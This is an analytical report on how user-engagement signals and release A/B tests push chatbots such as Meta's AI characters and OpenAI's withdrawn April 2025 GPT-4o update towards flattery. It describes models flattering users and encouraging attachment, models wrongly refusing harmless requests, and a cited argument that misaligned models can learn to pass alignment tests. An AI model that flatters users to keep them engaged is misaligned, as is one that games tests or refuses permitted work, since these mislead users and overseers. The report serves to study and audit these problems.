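lift = 100 × (test group's mean / control group's mean − 1)

Here n is the number of users in a group and Sᵢ is the total engagement of user i over the week. The periods appear to be days, since an appendix describes the first quantity as average daily participation. That would make breadth close to a retention measure, although the definition doesn't use that word.

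Suppose four users are active on seven, three, one and none of the seven days, and send 70, 12, 2 and 0 messages. Breadth is 11/28, or 39%, and depth, if it counts messages, is 84/3, or 28. Now suppose a new model leads the fourth user to send one message. Breadth rises to 12/28, a lift of 9%. Depth falls to 85/4, or about 21, a drop of 24%, although nobody has used the product less. The two metrics need to be read together because depth leaves out inactive users, so it can fall when a model attracts casual users and rise when a model drives them away.

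The eight versions released after the launch had these results. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Version | Date | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
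| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions with a positive lift, the best being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Every version except version 8 rose in breadth, and every version except version 12 rose in depth. Six versions therefore rose on both metrics, four of them by more than chance would easily explain, which is still a good record. The intervals are also more trustworthy than those in Meta's test of hearts, because the calculation treats each user, not each message, as one observation.

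All the lifts are relative, and Meta has not published the underlying levels. If the average person in the control group used a character on one day in seven, an 8.8% lift would mean about one extra day of use every eleven weeks. If each version was compared with the one before and the gains lasted, the eight lifts compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Nie and colleagues publish a rising curve of cumulative engagement without numbers, and say that model updates don't account for all of the rise.

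The lifts also mix changes to the model with changes to the product. Version 9 introduced images on request, which the team credits with a 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only baseline, essentially the version's whole lift. An auditor would therefore be wrong to attribute that lift to better conversation. In version 10, the model began generating images without being asked, when they would enliven the conversation. That change required training, so it belongs in the history of the weights.

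The table is weaker evidence for the model-selection route than it looks. To show that engagement decided which models were released, we would want to see a version that the team held back for poor engagement. Nie and colleagues describe all eight versions as deployed, including version 12. They must have dropped some candidates, since they tested training recipes as well as releases, but they don't list those candidates or state a minimum lift that a version had to reach.

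### The failure of version 12

Before testing a new version on users, the team estimates its quality by its win rate, which is how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, where its predecessor did better. In the test on users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

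Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted. Reinforcement learning had pushed it towards kinds of reply that the reward model had seldom seen in training and scored too highly. In describing version 12, they don't say which rewards it used, but they give its failure as one reason for not optimising the user-signal models directly, which might suggest that version 12 did so.

They concluded that a large gap between the two win rates is a warning, and that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, and that version had the largest breadth gain. They may have applied the limit to the pairwise reward model's figure, which was 64.0%. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes version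 12 from the successful versions much better than the 65% limit does. The gap was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

Version 13's 19.4% gain in depth, the best result in the table, came directly after version 12's 2.9% loss. If version 12 was the baseline, part of the gain was recovery, and version 13 was about 16% better than version 11 (0.971 × 1.194 ≈ 1.16). A dashboard showing only the latest comparison would count that recovery as new progress.

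### Did the characters also become easier to steer?

Nie and colleagues argue that engagement and instruction-following need not conflict. They used a language model to judge how often the chat model violated the personality, tone and topics specified by a character's creator. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

That fall is large, but it happened between March and August 2024, mostly before the public launch and entirely before the biggest engagement gains. On a broader set of tests covering all fifteen versions, violations fell from about 27% to 16%. The other measure of steerability, the score on a standard instruction-following test, rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, which is slightly below the unmodified Llama model's 87.5%. Much of that improvement may therefore have come from recovering an ability that early training had damaged.

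The annotators worked on both problems at once, ranking responses by how engaging they were, marking violations, and rewriting replies that broke character. The results show that a team can pursue the two goals together, but not that optimising for engagement makes a model more obedient. Staying in role may also be much of what makes a companion character engaging, in which case the two measures were unlikely to diverge.

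Some other abilities declined. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 68.0%, version 7 scored 50.5%, and version 14 scored 58.7%. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, the same three models scored 86.0%, 66.6%, and 55.8%. The losses may have been acceptable, since few people ask a chat character to write code, but they would matter more if Meta used the same weights elsewhere.

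### What an auditor would still have to ask for

The most basic gap is the definition of depth. Nie and colleagues call Sᵢ an aggregate measure of engagement but never define the behaviour it counts. It is probably messages sent, since the appendix on confidence intervals gives "total sends" as an example, but an auditor couldn't recompute any lift from that guess. The paper also gives no values for k and τ in the rejection sampling algorithm. It omits the proportions of the six kinds of training data, stating only that the team tuned them carefully.

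Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. In the main text, the share of harmless user requests that the model wrongly refused drops from over 20% to under 5%. In the appendix, it drops from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. The main text also describes a surge of emojis in versions 11 and 12, but the appendix shows them in about 16% of responses, fewer than in version 10. Different sets of test prompts could explain both discrepancies. Someone with access to the evaluation logs could check this quickly.

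A new version had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Meta has not published who then approved each release or what information they used. The acknowledgements thank product managers and executives by name for vision, guidance and support, so an auditor has some people to interview.

It is also unclear whose behaviour shaped the models. Meta assigned "eligible users" to the two arms of the tests but does not give their ages. Diallo reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) that Meta suspended teenagers' access worldwide in January 2026 while it developed a version for them, so teenagers had been using the characters until then. Their replies and thumbs-up may have helped to train p(continue) and p(thumb up), and their return visits may have counted towards breadth. An auditor could determine from the logs whether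 this happened.

Meta's published pipeline leaves out another possible path into the models. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* relays a Business Insider report on guidelines for contractors at Alignerr, a data-labelling firm. The contractors were helping to train AI Studio characters to write to users first, and the guidelines listed "re-engagement and user retention" as a purpose. It is unknown whether any of the fifteen versions included this work. If one did, the messages could have raised breadth by reminding people that the character was there, and a lift in the table might reflect those reminders rather than better conversation.

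Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, formatting, tone and instruction-following, but they report no measure of users' wellbeing. Positive sentiment rose from roughly 45% of responses to 60%. They take this as a sign that the characters became more uplifting and supportive, but positive sentiment would also rise if the characters had become more flattering.

At least part of this can be measured. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of chat models' social behaviour, tests among other things whether a model keeps people talking when that may be bad for them, and whether it encourages emotional attachment. Across 26 models from six companies, the Grok family went from the highest rate of violations to the lowest in 19 months, so developers can evidently change this behaviour. The benchmark appeared a year after version 15, but Meta could still run it on saved copies of versions 8 to 15 to see whether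 violations rose as engagement did. The benchmark covers only what models write, so to learn how users fared, Meta would have to keep asking people in both arms of a test how they were doing, for more than a week.

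## How can a metric steer a model that was never trained on it?

A company that never trains on retention can still use it to change its model, by building several versions and releasing the one whose test users came back most often. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much this model-selection route can change a model.

### Checkpoints, A/B tests and dashboards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that a company typically finishes development with several variants of a new model, which perform similarly overall but excel at different tasks. Picking one is a compromise, and a clear lead on one trusted measure can decide the choice.

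Engineers drop weaker checkpoints after automatic tests and run A/B tests on the rest. The A/B results appear on a launch dashboard beside figures such as cost, speed and safety scores. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's internal dashboards track daily active users and showed a rise in engagement after the company began relying more on user feedback.

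Suppose three candidate models pass every safety test and score within a point of each other on helpfulness. Their day-7 retention is 40.1%, 40.4% and 41.0%, so the company releases the third. If that model is also the most flattering, the product becomes more flattering, even if nobody wanted that or measured it. Test users had also liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

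### One reward per release

One writer on AI safety has compared this release rule to a very simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the training program reinforces responses that earn a reward of 1 and ignores those that earn 0. A company that releases an update only if retention does not fall does much the same with whole models. Engineers propose a change, test users' retention serves as the reward, and the company keeps the change or discards it. Over many releases, the changes that remain are the ones that kept users, even if engineers made each of them for an unrelated reason, such as fixing how the model formats code.

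Unlike training, which calculates how to adjust billions of weights, a release test can only accept or reject what engineers have already built. The same writer doubted that A/B tests had shaped models much by late 2025, because each test yields so little information. How much these tests can shape a model depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ, and how closely the trait in question is related to the metric.

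### How far can selection move a trait?

Take flattery as the trait, and suppose that someone could score every candidate for it. Assume that flattery scores and retention results both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across candidates, and measure each in standard deviations from the candidates' average. If r is the correlation between the two, then

flattery = r × retention result + remainder

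The remainder has nothing to do with retention, so it averages zero among winners as it does among losers. The expected flattery of the winner is therefore r times its expected retention result:

expected shift in flattery = r × e(n)

Here e(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Candidates (n) | e(n) | Shift in flattery if r = 0.3 |
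|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.59 |

A company may instead test one candidate at a time and block it only if retention falls. If the current version's retention equals the candidates' average, half of the candidates pass, and those that pass have an average retention result of √(2/π), or 0.80. Each released update then shifts flattery by about 0.80r, more than picking the better of two does. Because half of the candidates are blocked, the average shift per candidate tested is about 0.40r.

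With r = 0.3 and five candidates per release, five releases shift flattery by 5 × 0.35, or about 1.7 standard deviations. The resulting model is more flattering than about 96% of the versions the team might have built at the start. Testing the same 25 candidates in a single round would have shifted flattery by only 0.59 standard deviations, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates in each.

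The figure of 1.7 assumes one selection per release. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that each new batch is centred on the version just released and varies as much as the batch before. If engineers start each model from a neutral base, the shift never exceeds 0.35. If they study what won last time and build more of it, the shift could be larger than 1.7. Chance also affects the result, because most of the variation in flattery is unrelated to retention. Under the assumptions behind the 1.7 figure, about one company in five would end up with a model no more flattering than the one it started with.

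### What test noise does

A retention test measures true retention plus chance error. If 40% of users come back and each version gets 10,000 users, chance typically moves the result by about half a percentage point. Suppose the versions' true retention rates also vary by about half a point. Half of the variance in the results is then noise, so if flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with true retention, its correlation with the test result is only 0.21. Five releases then shift flattery by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1.7. With a million users per version, the chance error shrinks to a twentieth of a point and hardly weakens selection, so large companies can select more precisely than small ones.

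Noise also makes the winner look better than it is. In the same example, the best of five appears to beat the average candidate by 0.82 points but really beats it by 0.41. This error is a form of the "winner's curse". *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from regret, which is how much the company loses by not choosing the truly best version. If all five candidates were identical, regret would be zero, but the winner would still appear 0.58 points above average. A large gain on a launch dashboard is therefore weak evidence that selection changed anything.

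One remedy is cross-fitting, which estimates the winner's performance from users whose data did not help to choose it. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this removed bias best when the versions were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed a lot. The problem grows when a company adds up its successes, because the total includes the luck of every winner. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that technology companies estimate the cumulative effect of a year's product changes to decide where to invest. Meta's compounded release lifts may therefore be too high if the company chose its versions using the same tests that measured the lifts.

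### Chai's blended chatbot

Chai Research showed that a company can change retention substantially without any new training. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took three existing chat models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and picked one at random to write each reply. Each model read the whole conversation so far, including the other two models' replies, so each influenced what the others wrote next.

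The researchers assigned separate groups of new users to the blend, to each of its three components, and to OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, then followed them for thirty days. The blend had higher engagement and retention than any of its components or GPT-3.5, and used about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's compute. The paper is inconsistent about whether each group had 5,000 users or at least 10,000, and whether its main chart covers day 20 or day 30, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact margins.

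The length of the test also affected which system looked best. Vicuna, one of the three components, lost users quickly at first but more slowly later. Lu and colleagues estimated that Vicuna would catch up with the blend after about a year. A company that judged the two on 30-day retention would therefore choose the blend, even though Vicuna might do better in the second year.

The experiment isn't a pure case of a metric acting without training, because all three components already used a reward model to choose among possible replies, and Chai had trained those reward models on user engagement. Only the mixture was new, and it exists only in the software that decides which model answers, so an auditor who examined just the three sets of weights could not explain why the blend did better. Lu and colleagues also proposed training a classifier to pick the model most likely to give an engaging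 reply, using signals such as whether users regenerate a response. User behaviour would enter the classifier through its training labels, while the chat models' weights stayed the same.

### Leaderboards as stand-ins for product metrics

A company can also use user approval to choose between models before its own customers see them. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chat model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A vote measures satisfaction, much like the side-by-side choices that OpenAI collects in ChatGPT. It doesn't measure whether the voter would come back, and Arena's voters may differ from a company's customers.

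Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets companies submit several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels. Each variant stays up until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and the company gets the result privately. Arena tells visitors that their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward". Companies evidently value the service: *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluations reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of launch. Sam Altman wrote in a memo to OpenAI staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

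Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. If Meta had chosen the best of the 27 on votes alone, a trait correlated at 0.3 with votes would have shifted by about 0.6 standard deviations. Nobody outside Meta knows how much weight Meta gave the votes.

To see how much of a high score could be luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point difference corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. They also submitted two different finalists for another Cohere model. The finalists scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error overlap, so part of the 38-point difference may also be luck.

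Arena now marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Fresh votes correct the published score, much as cross-fitting does, but they don't undo the choice of variant. That choice affects the product only if the chosen variant reaches it. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They were adding the downloadable version separately. An auditor who assumed that the leaderboard entry and the release were the same checkpoint would have drawn a false arrow in the lineage graph.

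### Is selection too weak to matter?

Choosing one of n candidates provides at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Five releases, each chosen from five candidates, therefore provide fewer than 12 bits. Meta's training file of a million heart labels, a tenth of them positive, could hold up to about 470,000 bits. Selection therefore can't teach a model anything intricate. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye, sending love!" from the heart labels, but a release test could have favoured that habit only if some candidate already had it.

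However, the number of bits in a choice doesn't measure how much it affects the model's behavior. A single bit is enough to choose a model that flatters everyone over one that doesn't. That choice affects every reply, and no training set contains a record of it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that selecting models with a test is fundamentally different from training them on it. Suppose developers build 1,000 models and 100 are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the others. If the developers train without the test and then discard the models that fail it, they are left with 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones, so half of the remaining models are aligned. If they train the models to pass the test, the misaligned ones may learn to pass without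 becoming aligned, and the share of aligned models could stay at 10%.

By the same reasoning, selecting on retention is safer than training on it, since training can teach a model tricks that keep users without helping them. But if flattery is linked to retention, selecting on retention also favors flattery. The post acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for what developers want. For example, candidates trained on thumbs-up ratings have already been shaped by user approval before the A/B test begins.

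A company could measure how strongly selection on retention favors flattery by scoring every candidate it has tested for flattery, including the rejected ones, and correlating the scores with the retention results. It would need about 40 candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero. One launch would rarely supply that many, but a year or two of tests might.

### What if people return because the model is better?

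Retention also selects for good qualities. If usefulness correlates with retention at 0.5 and flattery at 0.3, the same five releases raise usefulness by 2.9 standard deviations and flattery by 1.7. Many users might accept that trade-off. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators took a similar view of votes, telling critics that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

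The link between retention and flattery might also be close to zero if, as Naveed and Fain's results suggest, extra flattery gains little once a model is already agreeable. But flattery can increase with retention without causing it. If the most capable candidates also happen to be the most flattering, selecting for retention will favour both traits.

A company could test whether flattery itself brings people back by randomly assigning users to two versions that differ in flattery and as little as possible in anything else. To judge whether retention tracks real value, it would need to measure other outcomes, such as whether the tax form was accepted, whether the code still ran a month later, or how users of a companion app said they were doing. If the candidates with the best retention also had the best outcomes, the objection would be largely right.

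### Can guardrail metrics offset the effect?

A guardrail metric is one that a candidate must not worsen, or must not worsen by more than a set amount, however well it does on the main metric. In principle, a guardrail can cancel the shift. If the company measures flattery accurately and subtracts r standard deviations of retention credit for each standard deviation of flattery, the combined score has no correlation with flattery. With r = 0.3, a candidate one standard deviation more flattering than average would need retention 0.3 standard deviations higher than a candidate of average flattery to get the same combined score.

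A simple limit on flattery does less, because candidates below the limit still compete on retention, and flattery can rise until it reaches the limit. It can rise further if the company compares each candidate only with the previous version. A rule that allows flattery to worsen by half a standard deviation per release would permit a rise of 2.5 standard deviations over five releases, more than the 1.7 expected from selection alone. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference version prevents this.

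A guardrail also covers only the traits someone thought to measure, and a noisy guardrail test lets some flattering candidates through. To check whether a guardrail worked, a company would need the guardrail scores for all candidates, the limits at each release, and a record of every time staff overrode those limits. It could then run the same flattery test on saved copies of the released versions. If flattery scores rose from release to release while every version passed the guardrail, the guardrail was too loose or was measuring the wrong thing.

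## What can outsiders reconstruct of the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two explanations, and two newspapers later interviewed people who had worked on the model, but OpenAI has not published the training files, the test results or the launch record. Outsiders can use these accounts to reconstruct much of a lineage graph, although the evidence is stronger for some arrows than for others.

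OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback and a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Schechner and colleagues reported on GPT-4o for the Wall Street Journal. Low (2025), a blogger, reposted a longer text of their article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. An auditor should check that text against the newspaper's own.

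An arrow in the graph can be based on a company statement, unnamed employees' accounts, or inference. A company statement isn't necessarily the most reliable of these. OpenAI's admission that it launched the model because test users liked it is convincing partly because it is embarrassing. But OpenAI gave its explanation of the technical cause a week after the release and called it an "early assessment".

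### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

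Staff called the April version HH and the version that replaced it GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The public knew both as GPT-4o, so a conversation from 28 April could have come from either HH with the corrected prompt or GG. An auditor with only the transcript and the public model name couldn't tell which.

GG is also a poor baseline for measuring sycophancy. OpenAI had released it in late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would show what the April update added, but would miss any sycophancy from earlier updates.

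### The graph, arrow by arrow

| From | To | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | An additional reward signal | OpenAI | Company statement |
| The additional reward signal | HH's weights | OpenAI | Company statement |
| Users' choices between two answers | Training of GPT-4o and later updates | Low | Unnamed employees |
| Users' choices between two answers | HH's weights | Follows if HH was one of those updates | Inference |
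| GPT-4o's popularity with users | Decision to keep training on user signals | Low | Unnamed employees |
| Intelligence and safety scores | A handful of candidates | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Unnamed employees |
| Preferences and daily return in A/B tests | HH as the leading candidate | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Unnamed employees |
| Expert testers' unease | Launch decision, which went against them | OpenAI | Company statement |
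| Test users' positive signals | Launch decision | OpenAI | Company statement |
| Daily return rate | Launch decision | Combines the two accounts | Inference |

OpenAI probably turned thumbs ratings into a reward signal by training a reward model on them. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new responses that no user has seen, so the company needs a way to predict how users would rate them. OpenAI doesn't describe that step. An auditor would ask for the model that makes these predictions, its training data and the dates of the ratings in that data. If some ratings came from conversations with GG, users' approval of one flattering version helped to train the next.

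OpenAI began using side-by-side choices earlier. People involved in training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI turned the users' choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on the public leaderboard Arena. In Low's copy of the article, people who worked on the model say its success led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

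This is an example of the settings route. Engineers kept a training method because the model was popular, and that method then let user approval influence later models through the label route. A file of side-by-side choices would document only the second step. The reporters also describe dashboards that showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users, the number of different people who use ChatGPT on a given day, and say that the company promoted those figures to staff at meetings and on Slack. It is plausible that the figures also influenced the choice of training method, but the article explicitly links that choice only to the model's success with users.

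The best evidence about the April 2025 update concerns model selection. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. One version, HH, stood out in those tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article doesn't give the number of sources for the earlier selection by intelligence and safety scores, so the evidence for that step is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the A/B tests.

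OpenAI's account supports this part of the graph but doesn't confirm all of it. The company wrote that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" as well as ratings and preferences, and that it launched the update because of positive signals from the users who tried it. It didn't say whether those signals included return visits, but it's reasonable to infer that they did, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return had become an important measure by then.

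The public evidence shows that the return rate favoured HH, but not that it changed OpenAI's decision. HH also won on users' preferences, so OpenAI might have released it even if nobody had measured return visits. To show that retention made the difference, an auditor would need to find that another candidate led on preferences or ratings, or that the people deciding would have held HH back without the return figures.

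### Thumbs, side-by-side choices, or both?

The accounts agree that user approval entered GPT-4o's training, that test users liked the April version, and that OpenAI released it although some experienced staff were uneasy. They differ over which kind of approval mattered. OpenAI discusses thumbs ratings in its explanation, while the Journal's reporters describe LUPO, which used choices between pairs of answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which could refer to either signal.

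Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices produce different training data and different errors. Training on thumbs ratings could give ChatGPT the biases towards farewells and certain topics that Meta found. Side-by-side choices should be less affected by those biases, because an easy or pleasant topic benefits both answers equally, but they can still favour the more flattering answer.

Both accounts could be true. If LUPO had shaped GPT-4o since 2024, the April thumbs signal would have added to existing training on approval. That would fit OpenAI's word "additional" and Altman's complaint about more than one update. However, the article that describes LUPO discusses GPT-4o in general and doesn't connect the method to HH, so that link is an inference.

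OpenAI's two explanations also differ on the role of thumbs ratings. In the first, OpenAI described the ratings as part of how it ordinarily teaches its models, and in the second as the basis of a reward signal introduced in the April update. Both accounts could be true if earlier versions used the ratings in another way, such as to choose training examples. The training configurations for GG and HH would show whether the reward signal was new or OpenAI had only changed how it used an existing one.

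Training on approval also made the A/B test a less independent check. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures in its tests, and it had just trained the model to earn them. Higher ratings in the test would show that the training had worked on real users, but not whether a higher rating still meant a better answer.

The accounts of the staff warnings differ as well. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said it had concluded that HH felt off. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been talking about the risk for some time.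 The date of the first message in the channel and a list of who had access to the channel would show what the company knew before the release.

### How could several good changes make a bad model?

OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on a combination of changes. Its engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model. The April update combined new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

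Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that memory makes the flattery more personal and raises its thumbs score to 1.0. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the total weight and the primary signal 70%, the rewards are:

| Changes included | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
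|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins only in the last row. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen the candid answer win every time. The numbers are invented, but they show why separate tests can miss the problem and why the weight on the thumbs signal matters. Without memory, the flattering answer wins only if that weight is more than a third of the total.

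The newspaper account is simpler. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and traced the problem to the excessive weight on liked exchanges. This may be a shorter description of the same finding, since giving one reward too much weight necessarily reduces the influence of the others. It could also be the conclusion staff reached after more work. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would help distinguish these explanations, but neither of OpenAI's own accounts reports such an experiment.

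### What is still missing

Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the update because they don't know how much weight the thumbs signal had, which columns were on the launch dashboard, how much return rates differed, or who made the decision. Lawsuits or subpoenas may reveal some of these facts.

The weight would show how far OpenAI had moved towards training on user approval. Meta's experiment with hearts showed how much such a move can matter, but the two companies' weights can't be compared on their own, because the same weight gives a signal more influence if its scores vary more. An auditor would therefore ask for the spread of each signal's scores as well as the weights.

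The dashboard's columns would show which considerations were weighed against each other. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the dashboard can't have had a column for it. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If the dashboard showed daily return next to preference votes and thumbs ratings, it included three measures of user approval and may have left out the testers' concerns. The dashboards of daily active users that Schechner and colleagues describe may also have been separate from whatever staff consulted at the launch.

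"More likely to come back" could describe a large effect or a trivial one. A gap of half a percentage point could easily be chance with 10,000 users per version, but would almost certainly be real with a million. OpenAI wrote that it tests on a small number of users, but it had 500 million a week at the time, so even 1% would be five million people. The "wow" increase in engagement that one employee described to the Journal's reporters came from training GPT-4o on user feedback in general, and shouldn't be attributed to HH. The length of the test is also unknown. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and a test lasting a few days would have had the same weakness.

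OpenAI identifies the decision-makers only as "we". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say that he approved it. The person who approved the launch may have seen only a summary. An auditor would want the approval itself, the material attached to it, and any message that passed on the Model Behavior team's concerns.

### The usage targets of autumn 2025

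After the rollback, OpenAI gave somewhat less weight to user approval. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

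In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so a 5% increase meant at least ten million more.

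The company could reach a target of this kind without changing the model, through advertising, a faster app or a launch in a new country. But Turley complained about the chatbot itself in the message, so an auditor has reason to look for changes in training during the following months. The target also measures daily users rather than hours of use, and a company can add daily users without making anyone's sessions longer. This matters because a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 981 participants, had found the worst mental and social outcomes among the people who used ChatGPT most, though those people might have been unhappier to begin with.

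Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December came closer to specifying a training method. Schechner and colleagues quote its instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which the longer text presents as the company's top priority. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) separately confirmed the memo through people familiar with the matter, but reported that Altman had not said exactly which fixes to prioritise. An auditor could settle how specific the instruction was by reading the memo itself. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses such declarations to tell employees to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal.

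Neither memo could have influenced HH, because OpenAI had released and withdrawn it months earlier. A lineage graph could show the memos as possible influences on later models, but confirming each link would require finding a reward weight, dataset or release rule that changed as a result. The public accounts don't identify any such change. They do show that, within eight months of the rollback, OpenAI's leaders had again asked for more daily users and more use of the kind of feedback that had contributed to the problem.

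### OpenAI's stated aims and release process

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came to do than about how much time they spend there. It also said it hoped that people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe for the long term. That month, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to maximise session length.

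Nothing in the reporting on HH contradicts this statement. Choosing a model that people return to daily is consistent with ignoring time spent, and OpenAI openly says that it pays attention to daily return. The October target goes further, but it concerns the same kind of measurement. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI reports that its daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching all-time highs and attributes the growth to computing power, research, products and revenue reinforcing one another.

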